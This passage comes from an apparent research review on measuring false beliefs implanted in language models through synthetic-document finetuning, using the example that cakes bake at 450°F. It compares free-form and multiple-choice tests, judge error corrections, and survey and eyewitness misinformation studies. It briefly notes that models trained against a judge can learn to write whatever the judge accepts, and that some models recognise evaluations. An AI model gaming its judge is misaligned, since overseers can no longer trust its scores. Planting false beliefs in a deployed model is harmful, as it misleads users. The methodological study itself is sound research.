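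The effect also appears in the model's internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after narrow training. Adding the average difference to a finetuned model's activations makes it write text like its training documents. With the difference added, a small model trained on the false cake facts responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a method for baking a cake.

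Salience can raise a free-form score without any increase in belief. When asked about maintaining bakery equipment, an unedited model would not normally mention oven temperatures, so the causal judge counts its answer as true and the Fermi judge calls it ambiguous. A model trained on the cake documents mentions 450°F, and its answer counts toward the implanted claim. The difference partly reflects belief and partly reflects how readily the model mentions the topic. The score can also understate belief if a model believes the claim but doesn't mention it. Researchers could roughly estimate the size of the problem by implanting a true fact with the same kind of documents and counting how often the model mentions it.

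Slocum and colleagues' two remedies for salience, the added web pages and the tag before each synthetic document, both matter. Salience rose without the web pages. The model is normally not trained to predict the tag, and when the researchers trained it to do so, belief fell, especially on the causal and Context Comparison tests. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also cut salience strongly, but it weakened the belief. *Narrow Finetuning* likewise finds that mixing in unrelated data mostly removes the traces, though the model sometimes learns the target less well. Even with the web pages and the tag, Slocum and colleagues' models mentioned the implanted topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

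### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even with clear instructions, a judge will mislabel some answers, and there is little evidence on how often belief judges do so. Sutradhar and Roger checked their judge's labels by hand on a sample of transcripts. Chandak and colleagues found near-perfect matching, but on mathematics problems with one right answer. It is harder to decide whether a paragraph about bakery budgets shows a belief in hot ovens. The 82% agreement with human annotators in *BenchMarker* may be a more realistic guide to a belief judge's accuracy.

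If researchers know how often the judge errs, they can correct the rate. They need its sensitivity q₁, the share of answers truly stating the implanted claim that it labels as such, and its specificity q₀, the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out. With θ as the true rate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the rate p that the judge will report:

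p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term is the correct detections and the second the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula, with q₀ and q₁ estimated from answers whose true labels are known.

Suppose people label 200 answers about cake, of which 100 state the implanted claim and 100 do not. The judge correctly labels 90 of the first group and 80 of the second, so q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.80. If it then labels 62% of the edited model's answers as implanted, the corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%, which is close to the uncorrected rate. But if it labels 20% of the unedited model's answers as implanted, the corrected rate is 0 / 0.70 = 0%, because false alarms account for all of those labels. The corrected belief change is therefore 60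 points, compared with 42 before correction. In general, if the judge has the same error rates on both models, the uncorrected change is the true change multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1.

This calculation treats every answer as either implanted or not, so ambiguous answers have to stay in the denominator. The correction also increases the standard error of the altered model's score, from about 8 points to 11 with 40 answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. If that value is 0.2, a one-point error in the judge's rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

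Using one set of labelled answers for several models also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on each. That is doubtful for implanted beliefs, since an altered model may state the claim outright where an unedited one hedges. If the judge raised false alarms on 5% of the altered model's answers instead of 20%, the corrected rate would be 67%. The assumption is even more doubtful for the models that Sutradhar and Roger trained with a judge's verdict as the reward, because a model can learn to write what the judge accepts. It is safer to label some answers from every model, including the unedited one.

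## Why the two formats can disagree about the same model

A model could write 450°F in 75% of the free-form answers that take a side but pick it in only 25% of two-option questions, even with thousands of samples and an error-free judge. Simple arithmetic shows what such a gap implies about the model's answers, and research on how models recall and recognise facts suggests why it occurs.

### A simple choice model

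Suppose a user asks the cake model for an oven temperature. Give every possible answer a weight, and assume that the model produces each answer with probability proportional to its weight. F is the weight of the false answer, 450°F, and T is the weight of the true one, 350°F. O is the weight of everything else, such as 400°F or a reply with no temperature. If the researchers discard everything else, the free-form implanted belief rate is on average

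F / (F + T).

Now the researchers list the two temperatures as lettered options and sample the model's choice. If listing them doesn't change the weight of 450°F relative to 350°F, the model again picks 450°F with probability F / (F + T), so the formats agree however large O is.

That condition is Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) states it in terms of a large set and a smaller set within it. The probability of choosing an item from the large set, given that the choice falls within the smaller set, equals the probability of choosing that item when only the smaller set is offered. Here the large set is everything the model could write, and the smaller set is the two temperatures.

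If the two formats differ on a single question by more than sampling noise or judge error can explain, the list of options changed the ratio of the weights. A preference for one letter can cause this, though asking with the options in both orders mostly cancels it.

The two formats can give different averages over many questions, because pooling free-form answers gives more weight to questions where the model takes a side more often. Suppose F, T and O are 90, 10 and 0 on one question and 1, 9 and 90 on another. If the list of options doesn't change the model's preference between the two sides, forced choice gives 90% and 10%, an average of 50%. Pooling the free-form answers gives (90 + 1) / (100 + 10) = 83%. Calculating the free-form rate for each question and then averaging the rates avoids this, but it requires many samples on questions where the model rarely takes a side.

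### Three cases

If the list multiplies F by a and T by b, the odds of the false answer become

(a / b) · (F / T).

In the earlier coding example, the weights were 30 for 450°F, 10 for 350°F and 60 for the rest, so the free-form rate is 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%. If seeing 350°F on the list brings back what the model learned from thousands of recipes, and this raises the weight for 350°F from 10 to 90, the forced-choice rate is 30 / (30 + 90) = 25%, which is 50 points lower than the free-form rate.

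The opposite can happen if the model has learned the false claim too weakly to produce it often. With weights of 2 for 450°F, 18 for 350°F and 80 for the rest, the free-form rate is 10%. If seeing 450°F as an option multiplies its weight, F, by ten, the forced-choice rate is 20 / (20 + 18), or about 53%.

A gap can also come purely from how researchers record the choice. Suppose editing moves the ratio of F to T from 1:99 to 30:70. In either format, researchers who sample answers would see F rise from 1% to 30%, while those who always take the likelier option would record 0% before and after the edit. Always taking the likelier option would also turn a much smaller move, from 45:55 to 55:45, into a rise from 0% to 100%.

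Subtracting the unedited model's score doesn't remove the effect of a list, because the list multiplies odds while the subtraction works on percentages. Suppose the unedited model scores 1% in free-form answers and the altered model scores 75%, a difference of 74 points. If the list multiplies T by nine for both models, their forced-choice scores are about 0.1% and 25%, a difference of 25 points. The difference in log odds is about 5.7 in both formats. Comparing log odds would therefore be better if the multiplier were the same for both models, but with only 40 questions, log odds are very noisy for scores near 0%.

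### How far a list can move the odds

Those multipliers are invented, but listing the options does change their odds. Within one fixed prompt, a language model automatically satisfies Luce's axiom, because dropping some tokens and rescaling the others doesn't change the ratios between their probabilities. But the list of options is part of the prompt, so changing the list makes the model compute new probabilities.

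Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this on 12 models. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third that was strictly worse on risk and return. Adding the third should not have changed the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. On their index, where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B) to 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). The order of each model's preferences stayed fairly stable but their strength changed, so its choices changed mainly when it was nearly indifferent.

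The size of the effect depends on whether the model reads the options together. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, added one option to a list of two labels for a text and measured the log odds between the right label and its strongest rival. The log odds typically moved by 0.7 to 1.1 in a small language model that had all the options in its prompt, but by at most 0.03 in a model that scored each option separately. A shift of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, which takes a 50% score to 73% or 27%. The ninefold multiplier assumed above is a shift of 2.2, which is large but not absurd.

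*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. With all the options listed, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing the option "not at all important", which had received very little probability, might change these figures to 75% and 15%. The odds between these two answers would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

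All three studies compare one list with another. Adding a list to a prompt that had none is a bigger change and may well shift the odds further, but none of the studies measured that.

### Recognising an answer without being able to recall it

People can often recognise a name they can't recall, and something similar is true of language models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently framed questions about it. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they didn't reason first.

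The direction of the question mattered too. A model that has read that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club can more easily say where Oasis first played than which band played its first gig there. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

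In extreme cases, a model can recognise an answer that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a model that ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but failed to write it in 1,000 attempts. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that a model could recall almost none of the author lists for academic papers with at most two citations, yet it picked the right list from four with 79% accuracy after correcting for guessing.

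Finetuning can widen the gap between multiple-choice and free-form scores. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model for a specialist subject cut its free-form score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores on two other benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. These scores are only loosely comparable because the questions were different. But SDF is also finetuning, so it could also leave a model able to recognise 350°F but much less likely to write it.

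With implanted beliefs, recognition can raise or lower the score, because the model may recognise the implanted answer, the true one or both. The closest evidence comes from *The Future of Facts*, in which Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could answer an open question about a fact, and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. A lightly trained model was therefore much like the one that rarely writes 450°F but picks it from a list.

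The researchers then replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. When answering open questions, the models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still accepted it, and they accepted the new one too.

The result from Davidson and colleagues resembles the model that writes 450°F in a free-form answer but picks 350°F when it is listed as an option. But they asked about one answer at a time, and a model that accepts both answers separately must still choose between them in a multiple-choice question. The old answers in their study also came from recent finetuning, and a fact learned from thousands of recipes is probably easier to recognise.

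### Several wordings of one answer

Some multiple-choice tests compute the probability that the model would write the text of each option and pick the highest, rather than asking for a letter. This can select the wrong option because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition*. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub". If the right option on the list is "whirlpool bath", it may be left with less probability than "puddle". Likewise, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.".

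The cake claim has the same problem, since a model might write 450°F, 450 degrees or 230°C. Suppose it gives the exact string "450°F" a probability of 0.25 and other wordings of that temperature 0.35, while "350°F" gets 0.30 and its other wordings 0.05. Scoring only the two exact strings gives the implanted claim 0.25 / 0.55 = 45%. A judge that accepts any wording in free-form answers gives the claim 0.60 / 0.95 = 63%, even though the model's beliefs are the same.

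Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:". This favours options that the question makes more likely over options that are just common phrases. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on the science benchmark OpenBookQA from 33% to 58%, but it did worse than simpler methods on some other benchmarks.

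*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a quick check for whether wording could have changed the result. Competition can't change the chosen option if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the cake example, the unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.45 and the gap is 0.05, so competition could have changed the chosen option.

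Asking the model for a letter avoids the problem because each option then has only one form. But the letter format has its own effects on the results. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that choosing letters and scoring option text give different results depending on the task.

### Signs of a test, and habits of answering

A question that lists two temperatures also looks like an exam or a dispute. Exams reward the textbook answer, and a model trained on many exams might favour 350°F for that reason alone. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Davidson and colleagues noticed that recent frontier models sometimes recognised their questions as an evaluation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier studies and concludes that forced choice changes models' answers, though the direction varies between studies. It also raises the concern that the wording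 of options can reveal to a model what a question is meant to test.

Training in how to answer users can also make the formats disagree. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, declined most of Davidson and colleagues' open questions on thinly covered topics, probably because OpenAI trained it to, but it didn't show this caution when asked to verify claims. In the choice model, declining adds to O and does no harm if it takes equally from F and T. But if a language model declines mainly when it would otherwise have stated something surprising, such as 450°F, the free-form rate falls and the forced-choice rate does not.

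Some models also tend to say yes. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller versions of frontier models kept more of the larger models' ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones. This tendency would inflate scores on a question like "Should cakes bake at 450°F?" but would matter less when the model has to pick between two temperatures.

### Writing one answer and endorsing another

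Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement directly by using the same model as both generator and validator. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts by defining a model as consistent if it answers a question and then, when shown its own answer, labels it as correct. This definition is flawed because a model that labels every answer as correct would score perfectly.

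The gap can be large even in strong models. Davidson and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 was asked for the score of an NBA game from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score instead, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If these two judgments are independent, the model accepts only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong score in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest. If it chose correctly in half of those remaining cases, it would score 84% on a two-option question, compared with 50% when it has to write the answer.

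Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the probabilities that models assign to text with their answers to prompts about it. For example, they measured whether a model gave "arrow" or "interview" a higher probability after "The archer released the", and also asked it which word was more likely to come next. The probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as the prompted answers, and the two agreed less as the prompts became less direct. The models also judged grammar more accurately when given a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence together than when given each sentence alone. This fits the idea that listing the true answer helps a model identify it, although the six models were from 2022 or earlier and the task did not test factual knowledge.

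Some disagreement is reasonable, however. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right answers to a question, but a sensible speaker will say the first far more often. A validator should accept both, so its scores shouldn't simply match the generator's. They imagine an agent that never gives an answer it thinks wrong when asked for a right one, and never gives one it thinks right when asked for a wrong one. For such an agent,

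v / (1 − v) = (g / g′) · r.

Here v is the agent's probability that the answer is valid, g is how often it gives the answer when asked for a right one, and g′ is how often it does so when asked for a wrong one. The factor r compares how readily the agent gives the answer in the two situations, given what it believes about the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues set r to about 1, so dividing by g′ corrects for how common the answer is. Training models with this correction raised the correlation between generator and validator by up to 27 points over the best earlier method.

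The same correction might help separate belief from salience. Suppose the cake model writes 450°F in 60% of its answers when asked for the usual temperature, and in 30% when asked for a wrong one. The ratio is 2, which implies a degree of belief of 67%. If it wrote 450°F in 60% of answers to both requests, the implied belief would be only 50%, and much of the free-form score would reflect how readily the model produces that temperature. This is a rough guide at best, because models get little training in giving wrong answers on purpose, and r may be far from 1 for an answer that the model was recently finetuned to give.

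### What the choice model predicts

The arithmetic is certain, and there is good evidence that listing answer options changes the odds and that models can recognise answers they can't produce. The predictions below rest on the inference that these effects carry over to a false claim implanted on top of a well-known truth.

For weakly held claims, multiple-choice tests should give higher belief scores than free-form tests. The model has seen the claim too rarely to bring it up unaided but often enough to recognise it, so listing the options mainly raises F. The difference should be greatest when the true answer is missing from the options or is also unfamiliar, as with events after the knowledge cutoff.

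The two formats should nearly agree on strongly held claims. If the odds of the false answer are 99:1, even a ninefold boost to the true answer leaves the score at 92%. Sampling the answer instead of taking the likelier option should also make little difference.

Implausible claims should show the reverse of the pattern for weak ones if training was heavy enough to make the model write them. The model then writes 450°F because it was recently trained on thousands of documents about that temperature, but it still recognises 350°F, so MCQ Distinguish should score lower than free-form answers. An option that repeats a familiar phrase from the training documents would work against this by raising F. MCQ Knowledge should stay high whenever 350°F isn't among the options. If side-by-side tests after SDF still show two-option questions scoring well above free-form answers for most egregious claims,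 recognition of the true answer is probably not the main reason the formats disagree.

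## What survey and memory research found about closed and open questions

People also answer differently when they pick from a list than when they reply in their own words. Survey researchers measure this with split-sample experiments, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups, ask each group the same question in a different form and compare the answers. Schuman and Presser (1977) revived this line of research, which had flourished in the 1940s. Among other things, they compared open questions with closed ones, and agree-disagree statements with forced choices.

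### One question with and without a list

Their best-known result, from a 1981 book, comes from a question about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% of respondents chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list of answers, but only about 5% gave an answer of that kind when there was no list.

People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups presumably held much the same views. But respondents can't tell from an open question what sort of answer is expected. A parent might reply "arithmetic" or "good manners" and still agree, on seeing the list, that independent thinking matters more. Respondents who see a list also rarely give answers outside it. So 5% of one group thought of independent thinking on their own, while 62% of the other preferred it to the rest of the list.

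"What makes a good cake?" is open in the same way, and a model that believed cakes should be baked at 450°F might answer it by talking about butter and sugar. An answer to "What temperature should the oven be?" is much less likely to leave out the belief, so a 57-point gap on that question would need another explanation.

Schuman and Presser wrote that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions" (quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*). They recommend systematically comparing open and closed forms when researchers start developing a new question, because the wording of an open question can unintentionally restrict the answers.

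Opinion questions have no correct answer to check either format against. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, separate them from factual questions, where each respondent has a true value that researchers could in theory find out. An implanted belief mixes the two, because it concerns a fact that anyone can look up, such as how hot an oven should be, but there is nowhere to look up what the model believes about that fact.

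Tests of political knowledge are a closer parallel. In the 2012 American National Election Studies, only 13% of respondents could say in their own words that John Roberts was chief justice of the United States, though another 18% came close. When the same survey programme listed some names, 69% picked Roberts. But only 34% picked him from a list in a 2012 Pew survey, so the advantage of recognition over recall may not be as large as it first appears.

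An experiment in March 2017 found that the choice of wrong answers affected scores more than whether there was a list of options at all. In it, 1,961 American adults answered the same questions about the Supreme Court and the Senate, with different lists or no list. A list of three options, with obscure names as the wrong answers, raised the share of correct answers by 35 points over the open question. A list of five options, with tempting wrong answers such as the former chief justice William Rehnquist, raised it by only 6 points.

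The choice of wrong options matters for MCQ Knowledge. If the options are 150°F, 212°F, 450°F and 900°F, a model that has never read a synthetic document will probably choose 450°F because it is the least absurd. If the options besides 450°F are 325°F, 375°F and 400°F, it probably won't. Two research groups could therefore report very different scores for the same model and claim, even if both use four-option questions.

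### Guesses that look like beliefs

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to let people say "don't know". The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that some people know the answer but are reluctant to guess, so a test that invites "don't know" partly measures willingness to guess. Luskin and Bullock replied in 2011 with experiments that encouraged "don't know", treated it neutrally or left it out. They found little hidden knowledge, as most of the extra correct answers looked like lucky guesses.

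Suppose 40% of people answer a four-option question correctly, 20% answer wrongly and 40% say they don't know. If the researchers remove the "don't know" option and those people guess blindly, the correct share rises by 10 points to 50%, and only a rise beyond that suggests hidden knowledge. The guesses also add 10 points to each wrong answer, so if 5% of people chose a particular falsehood before, 15% would now appear to believe it.

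Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap?*, found that common features of commercial survey questions inflate the gap between the factual beliefs of rival party supporters by 40%, partly because they lead people who don't know the answer to give one anyway. Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, argue that surveys generally overstate how many people believe falsehoods because they don't separate misinformation from ignorance and from less confident belief. A two-option belief test similarly produces an answer from a model that would otherwise have declined to give one. If neither version of the model has information about an obscure event, each should score near 50%.

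Asking people how sure they are only partly separates beliefs from guesses. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, used five surveys in which the same people answered the same questions twice. People who had been 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, compared with about 0.75 for people who had been 100% certain of a falsehood. Graham calls many of these false answers "miseducated" guesses. For example, a respondent who believes that the media make up stories about politicians may infer that a true one is false.

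Graham's benchmark would work well for models. Researchers could reword the questions on which an altered model seemed certain of 450°F, ask them again, and compare the drop in certainty with the drop for facts it learned in ordinary training. Some decline is inevitable, because selecting the highest scores also selects lucky ones. A much steeper decline for the implanted claim would suggest that the first scores overstated the belief.

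### Agreeing with whatever the question says

Some people agree with almost any statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, tested for it by asking about both a claim and its reverse. They found that acquiescence inflated estimates of how many people held conspiracy beliefs and misperceptions by up to 50%. It appeared with true-false questions, agreement scales and numerical probabilities.

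Suppose a share y of respondents agrees with everything, and a share b of the rest believes the claim while the others believe its reverse. The rates of agreement with the claim, A, and with its reverse, R, are then

A = y + (1 − y)b and R = y + (1 − y)(1 − b).

Adding them gives y = A + R − 1, and then b = (A − y) / (1 − y). If a model agrees with "cakes should bake at 450°F" in 70% of trials and with "cakes should bake at 350°F" in 50%, y is 20% and b is about 63%. These formulas assume that a model accepts exactly one of the two temperatures unless it is simply being agreeable. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained accepted both the old answer and the new one, which the formulas would wrongly count as agreeableness.

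Making people choose between two claims avoids the problem, because they can't agree with both. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that turning an agree-disagree item about women in politics into a balanced choice changed the results in 1974, and that the effect generally replicated in 1982.

*Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* (Clifford and Sullivan, 2023) tested whether asking people about a conspiracy theory can lead them to believe it. The experiment covered 18 theories and compared two question formats. One described an event and asked respondents whether they agreed with a conspiratorial explanation. The other asked them to choose between that explanation and a conventional one, or to answer "unsure". Earlier work by Clifford, Kim and Sullivan had found that fewer people endorse conspiracy theories in the second format. In the new experiment,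 a single agree-disagree question raised endorsement a week later by 3.2 points, from a baseline of about 21%. The second format caused no detectable rise, but the difference between the formats was statistically clear only for people who had seen the question once, not for those who had seen it three times.

People endorse a false claim less often when they see a sensible alternative beside it. This fits the idea that listing 350°F cues what a model learned before the false belief was implanted. The week-long effect of the question itself shouldn't carry over to models, because researchers can put each question to a fresh copy with no record of the last one, which they can't do with a person.

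Respondents may also choose an answer they don't believe, to make their own party look good or the other one look bad. Researchers test for this expressive responding by paying for correct answers. If payment changes an answer, the unpaid one was probably not a sincere best guess. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber found in 2015 that small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' factual answers by more than half. But payment doesn't remove every bias, since Hill and Roberts found acquiescence both with and without it. Like betting, payment has no direct equivalent for a model.

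### The hammer and the screwdriver

The closest human parallel to implanting a belief comes from research on eyewitness memory. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues developed an experiment in which people see an event, later receive a false detail about it, and then take a memory test. In a 1985 version, participants watched slides of a maintenance man stealing money and a calculator from an office. His toolbox contained a hammer. The misled group then read an account that called it a screwdriver, while the control group's account called it only a "tool". Both groups then had to choose whether the slides had shown a hammer or a screwdriver.

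Misled participants chose the hammer much less often than the control group did. Loftus took such results as evidence that the false detail had damaged the original memory, either by overwriting it or by making it harder to retrieve.

Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza, who designed the 1985 version, showed that the same result could arise even if the false detail damaged no one's memory. Suppose 40% of participants remember the hammer and the rest never noticed it. In the control group, the other 60% guess and half of them are right, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, suppose two-thirds of those who never noticed the hammer choose the screwdriver because they remember reading about it. The remaining 20% of the group guess, so the score is 40% + 10% = 50%. The misled group scores 20 points lower, although the false detail only filled a gap in some people's memories and erased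 no one's memory of the hammer.

They solved this by taking the screwdriver off the test. Participants now chose between the hammer and a wrench, which had not appeared in the slides or the account. In the example above, both groups would score 70%. If the false detail had damaged people's memory of the hammer, the misled group should still do worse.

On the standard test, misled participants were right 37% of the time and the control group 72%. The modified test removed one option, which reduced this 35-point gap to about 3 points. Across six experiments, misled participants averaged about 72% on the modified test and the control group about 75%, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no evidence of damage to the original memory.

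### The replies

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, accepted that the standard test alone could not show why people chose the screwdriver. Some might have been going along with the experimenter, although in an earlier experiment Loftus and colleagues could clearly identify only 12% of misled participants as doing that. But the 1985 paper argued that the modified test was not sensitive enough to detect a small impairment. Someone who has lost the memory still has an even chance of choosing the hammer from the two options, so the test detects only half of the losses.

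They proposed a test in which people spread 100 points over four options. A fairly confident person might put 70 on the hammer and 10 on each of the others, while someone guessing would put 25 on each. Benzing's undergraduate thesis used this test and found that misinformation had an effect even with the modified options, though a much smaller one than with the original options. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), a replication co-authored by Loftus, also used four options and point betting. It too found an effect, but a smaller one than on a two-option test.

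Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, pooled 44 comparisons that used the modified test, only 14 of which were individually significant. Overall, misled participants scored 71.7% and control participants 75.8%, a statistically significant difference. Doubling the 4.1-point gap to allow for lucky guesses gives a memory loss of about 8 points. Journals may have favored positive results, so the true loss could be smaller.

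People can also answer a forced-choice question correctly without remembering the original item, since someone who has forgotten the hammer may still be sure that there was no wrench. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, therefore asked 72 students separate true-or-false questions about each item. The items were brands of soft drink and magazine. In the results below, the original item is a Coke can, the false suggestion is 7-Up and the new item is Sunkist.

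| Answer | Control group | Misled group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepted the original (Coke) | 65% | 43% |
| Correctly rejected the suggestion (7-Up) | Not applicable | 38% |
| Correctly rejected a new item (Sunkist) | 76% | 76% |

Misled students were just as good at rejecting a drink that had never appeared, which explains why the modified test found so little, but they were much worse at recognising the Coke. Yet 19% of them accepted both the Coke and the 7-Up, so some people had both memories. Misled students were also more confident when they wrongly accepted the 7-Up than when they correctly rejected it.

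Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) tested recall in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*. They warned participants that the account contained errors and asked them to write down everything they remembered from either source. Participants recalled 36.8% of the original details when the account had contradicted them and 47.2% when it had not. Guessing could explain some of this result, but a gap remained when they kept only the items where guessing made little difference (36.5% against 49.0%).

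Another objection is that a forced choice hides memories that blend what people saw with what they later read. In earlier experiments by Loftus, people saw a green car, read that it was blue, and then picked its colour from a wheel of 30 strips. Many picked a bluish green. A test offering only green and blue would have classified each of them as either remembering the colour or not.

### The same tests for the cake model

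These designs apply almost directly to tests for implanted beliefs. The hammer becomes 350°F, the screwdriver becomes 450°F, and the wrench becomes a third temperature, such as 400°F, that neither the recipes nor the synthetic documents recommend.

| Options | In the memory experiments | What the model's choice can show |
|---|---|---|
| 350°F or 450°F | Standard test | Which version wins when both are present |
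| 350°F or 400°F | Modified test | Whether the original knowledge survives |
| 450°F or 400°F | No equivalent above | Whether the model absorbed the new claim |
| Each temperature separately, true or false | Tversky and Tuchin's test | Whether both versions survive together |

The standard test corresponds to MCQ Distinguish. MCQ Knowledge without the true answer reverses the modified test by removing the original item, whereas McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the suggested one. Removing the implanted answer, 450°F, could make the implanting look like it had no effect, and removing the true answer, 350°F, could make it look like a complete success.

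Under the choice model, these results could be far apart. Suppose the unedited model gives 350°F a weight of 98 and 400°F a weight of 2, with almost nothing on 450°F, and training changes these weights to 20, 2 and 78. If listing the options doesn't change their relative weights, the altered model picks 350°F over 450°F in 20% of trials, and 450°F over 400°F in about 98%. On the modified test, it picks 350°F over 400°F in 91% of trials, compared with 98% before training. That is a drop of only 7 points, even though the weight on the true answer, 350°F, has fallen by four-fifths. Loftus and colleagues complained about the same insensitivity, but here it arises because 400°F is a weak competitor, not because of guessing.

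True-or-false questions about all three temperatures would also fix the acquiescence formula. If a model accepts 450°F in 70% of trials, 350°F in 50% and 400°F in 5%, it probably holds both the 450°F and 350°F versions in some form. If it instead accepts 400°F in 45% of trials, it is mostly saying yes regardless of the temperature.

Blends are easier to detect in a model than in a person because researchers can sample the model's answer many times. A model that writes 400°F every time has blended 350°F and 450°F. One that writes 350°F half the time and 450°F the other half has the same average but holds two competing answers. Researchers can see this difference if they record the temperature in each answer, but not if a judge just labels 400°F as ambiguous.

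### Whether models answer surveys as people do

The designs of these survey experiments may transfer to language models even if the human results do not. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on changes in question wording that are known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options. The models' answers generally did not shift as people's do, especially in models trained further on human feedback. The nine models were also sensitive to changes that hardly affect people, such as typing errors.

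Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found a more basic problem in 2023 when they put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and the models tended to choose the letter A. When the researchers randomised the order, the answers moved towards an even spread over all the options, whatever the model's size. This is partly because the questions are about things like age and income, which a model doesn't have. That explanation doesn't apply to questions about oven temperatures, because a model has learned an answer to those.

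Röttger and colleagues (2024) made the comparison closest to this subject, using the Political Compass Test, a list of 62 statements with four levels of agreement. Many models would not choose a level unless the prompt forced them to. Their answers changed when they were forced, varied with how the prompt forced them, and changed again when they wrote freely about the same issues. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. Smolin and Wilder found more recently that the strongest models judge cases fairly consistently across formats, which suggests that newer models may be steadier, at least on questions that give them something to judge.

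Several of the usual explanations for human behaviour have no obvious counterpart in a model. People save effort by choosing the first acceptable option, particularly when a question is long or difficult. A model that replies with a single letter does the same amount of computation whether the options are easy or hard, so any preference for early options must have another cause. Survey researchers use anonymous questionnaires to reduce embarrassment, but this would be pointless with a model, which has no reputation to protect. However, training a model to be polite or cautious can produce answers like those that embarrassment produces in people, and so can a tendency to go along with the user.

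The most important difference between people and models is memory search. Belli and colleagues suggest that people who find the screwdriver in memory stop looking, while a test without the screwdriver makes them search longer, until some of them find the hammer. Consistent with this, Loftus and colleagues found in 1989 that misled participants took longer to choose the original item on the modified test. A model that chooses a letter without reasoning first can't search longer in this way. If it returns to 350°F when 450°F is removed from the list, the likelier explanation is that it had retained 350°F all along but favored 450°F.

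## Knowledge-editing benchmarks: comparing probabilities and reading generated text

Researchers who edit a model's weights directly often measure success by comparing the probabilities of two continuations. They give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The usual oven temperature for a cake is", and count the edit as a success if the new answer, 450°F, is now more probable than the old one, 350°F. The prompt lists no options and the researchers don't read any generated text, but this is still a forced-choice probe because the result depends only on which of the two answers is more probable.

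### How CounterFact scores an edit

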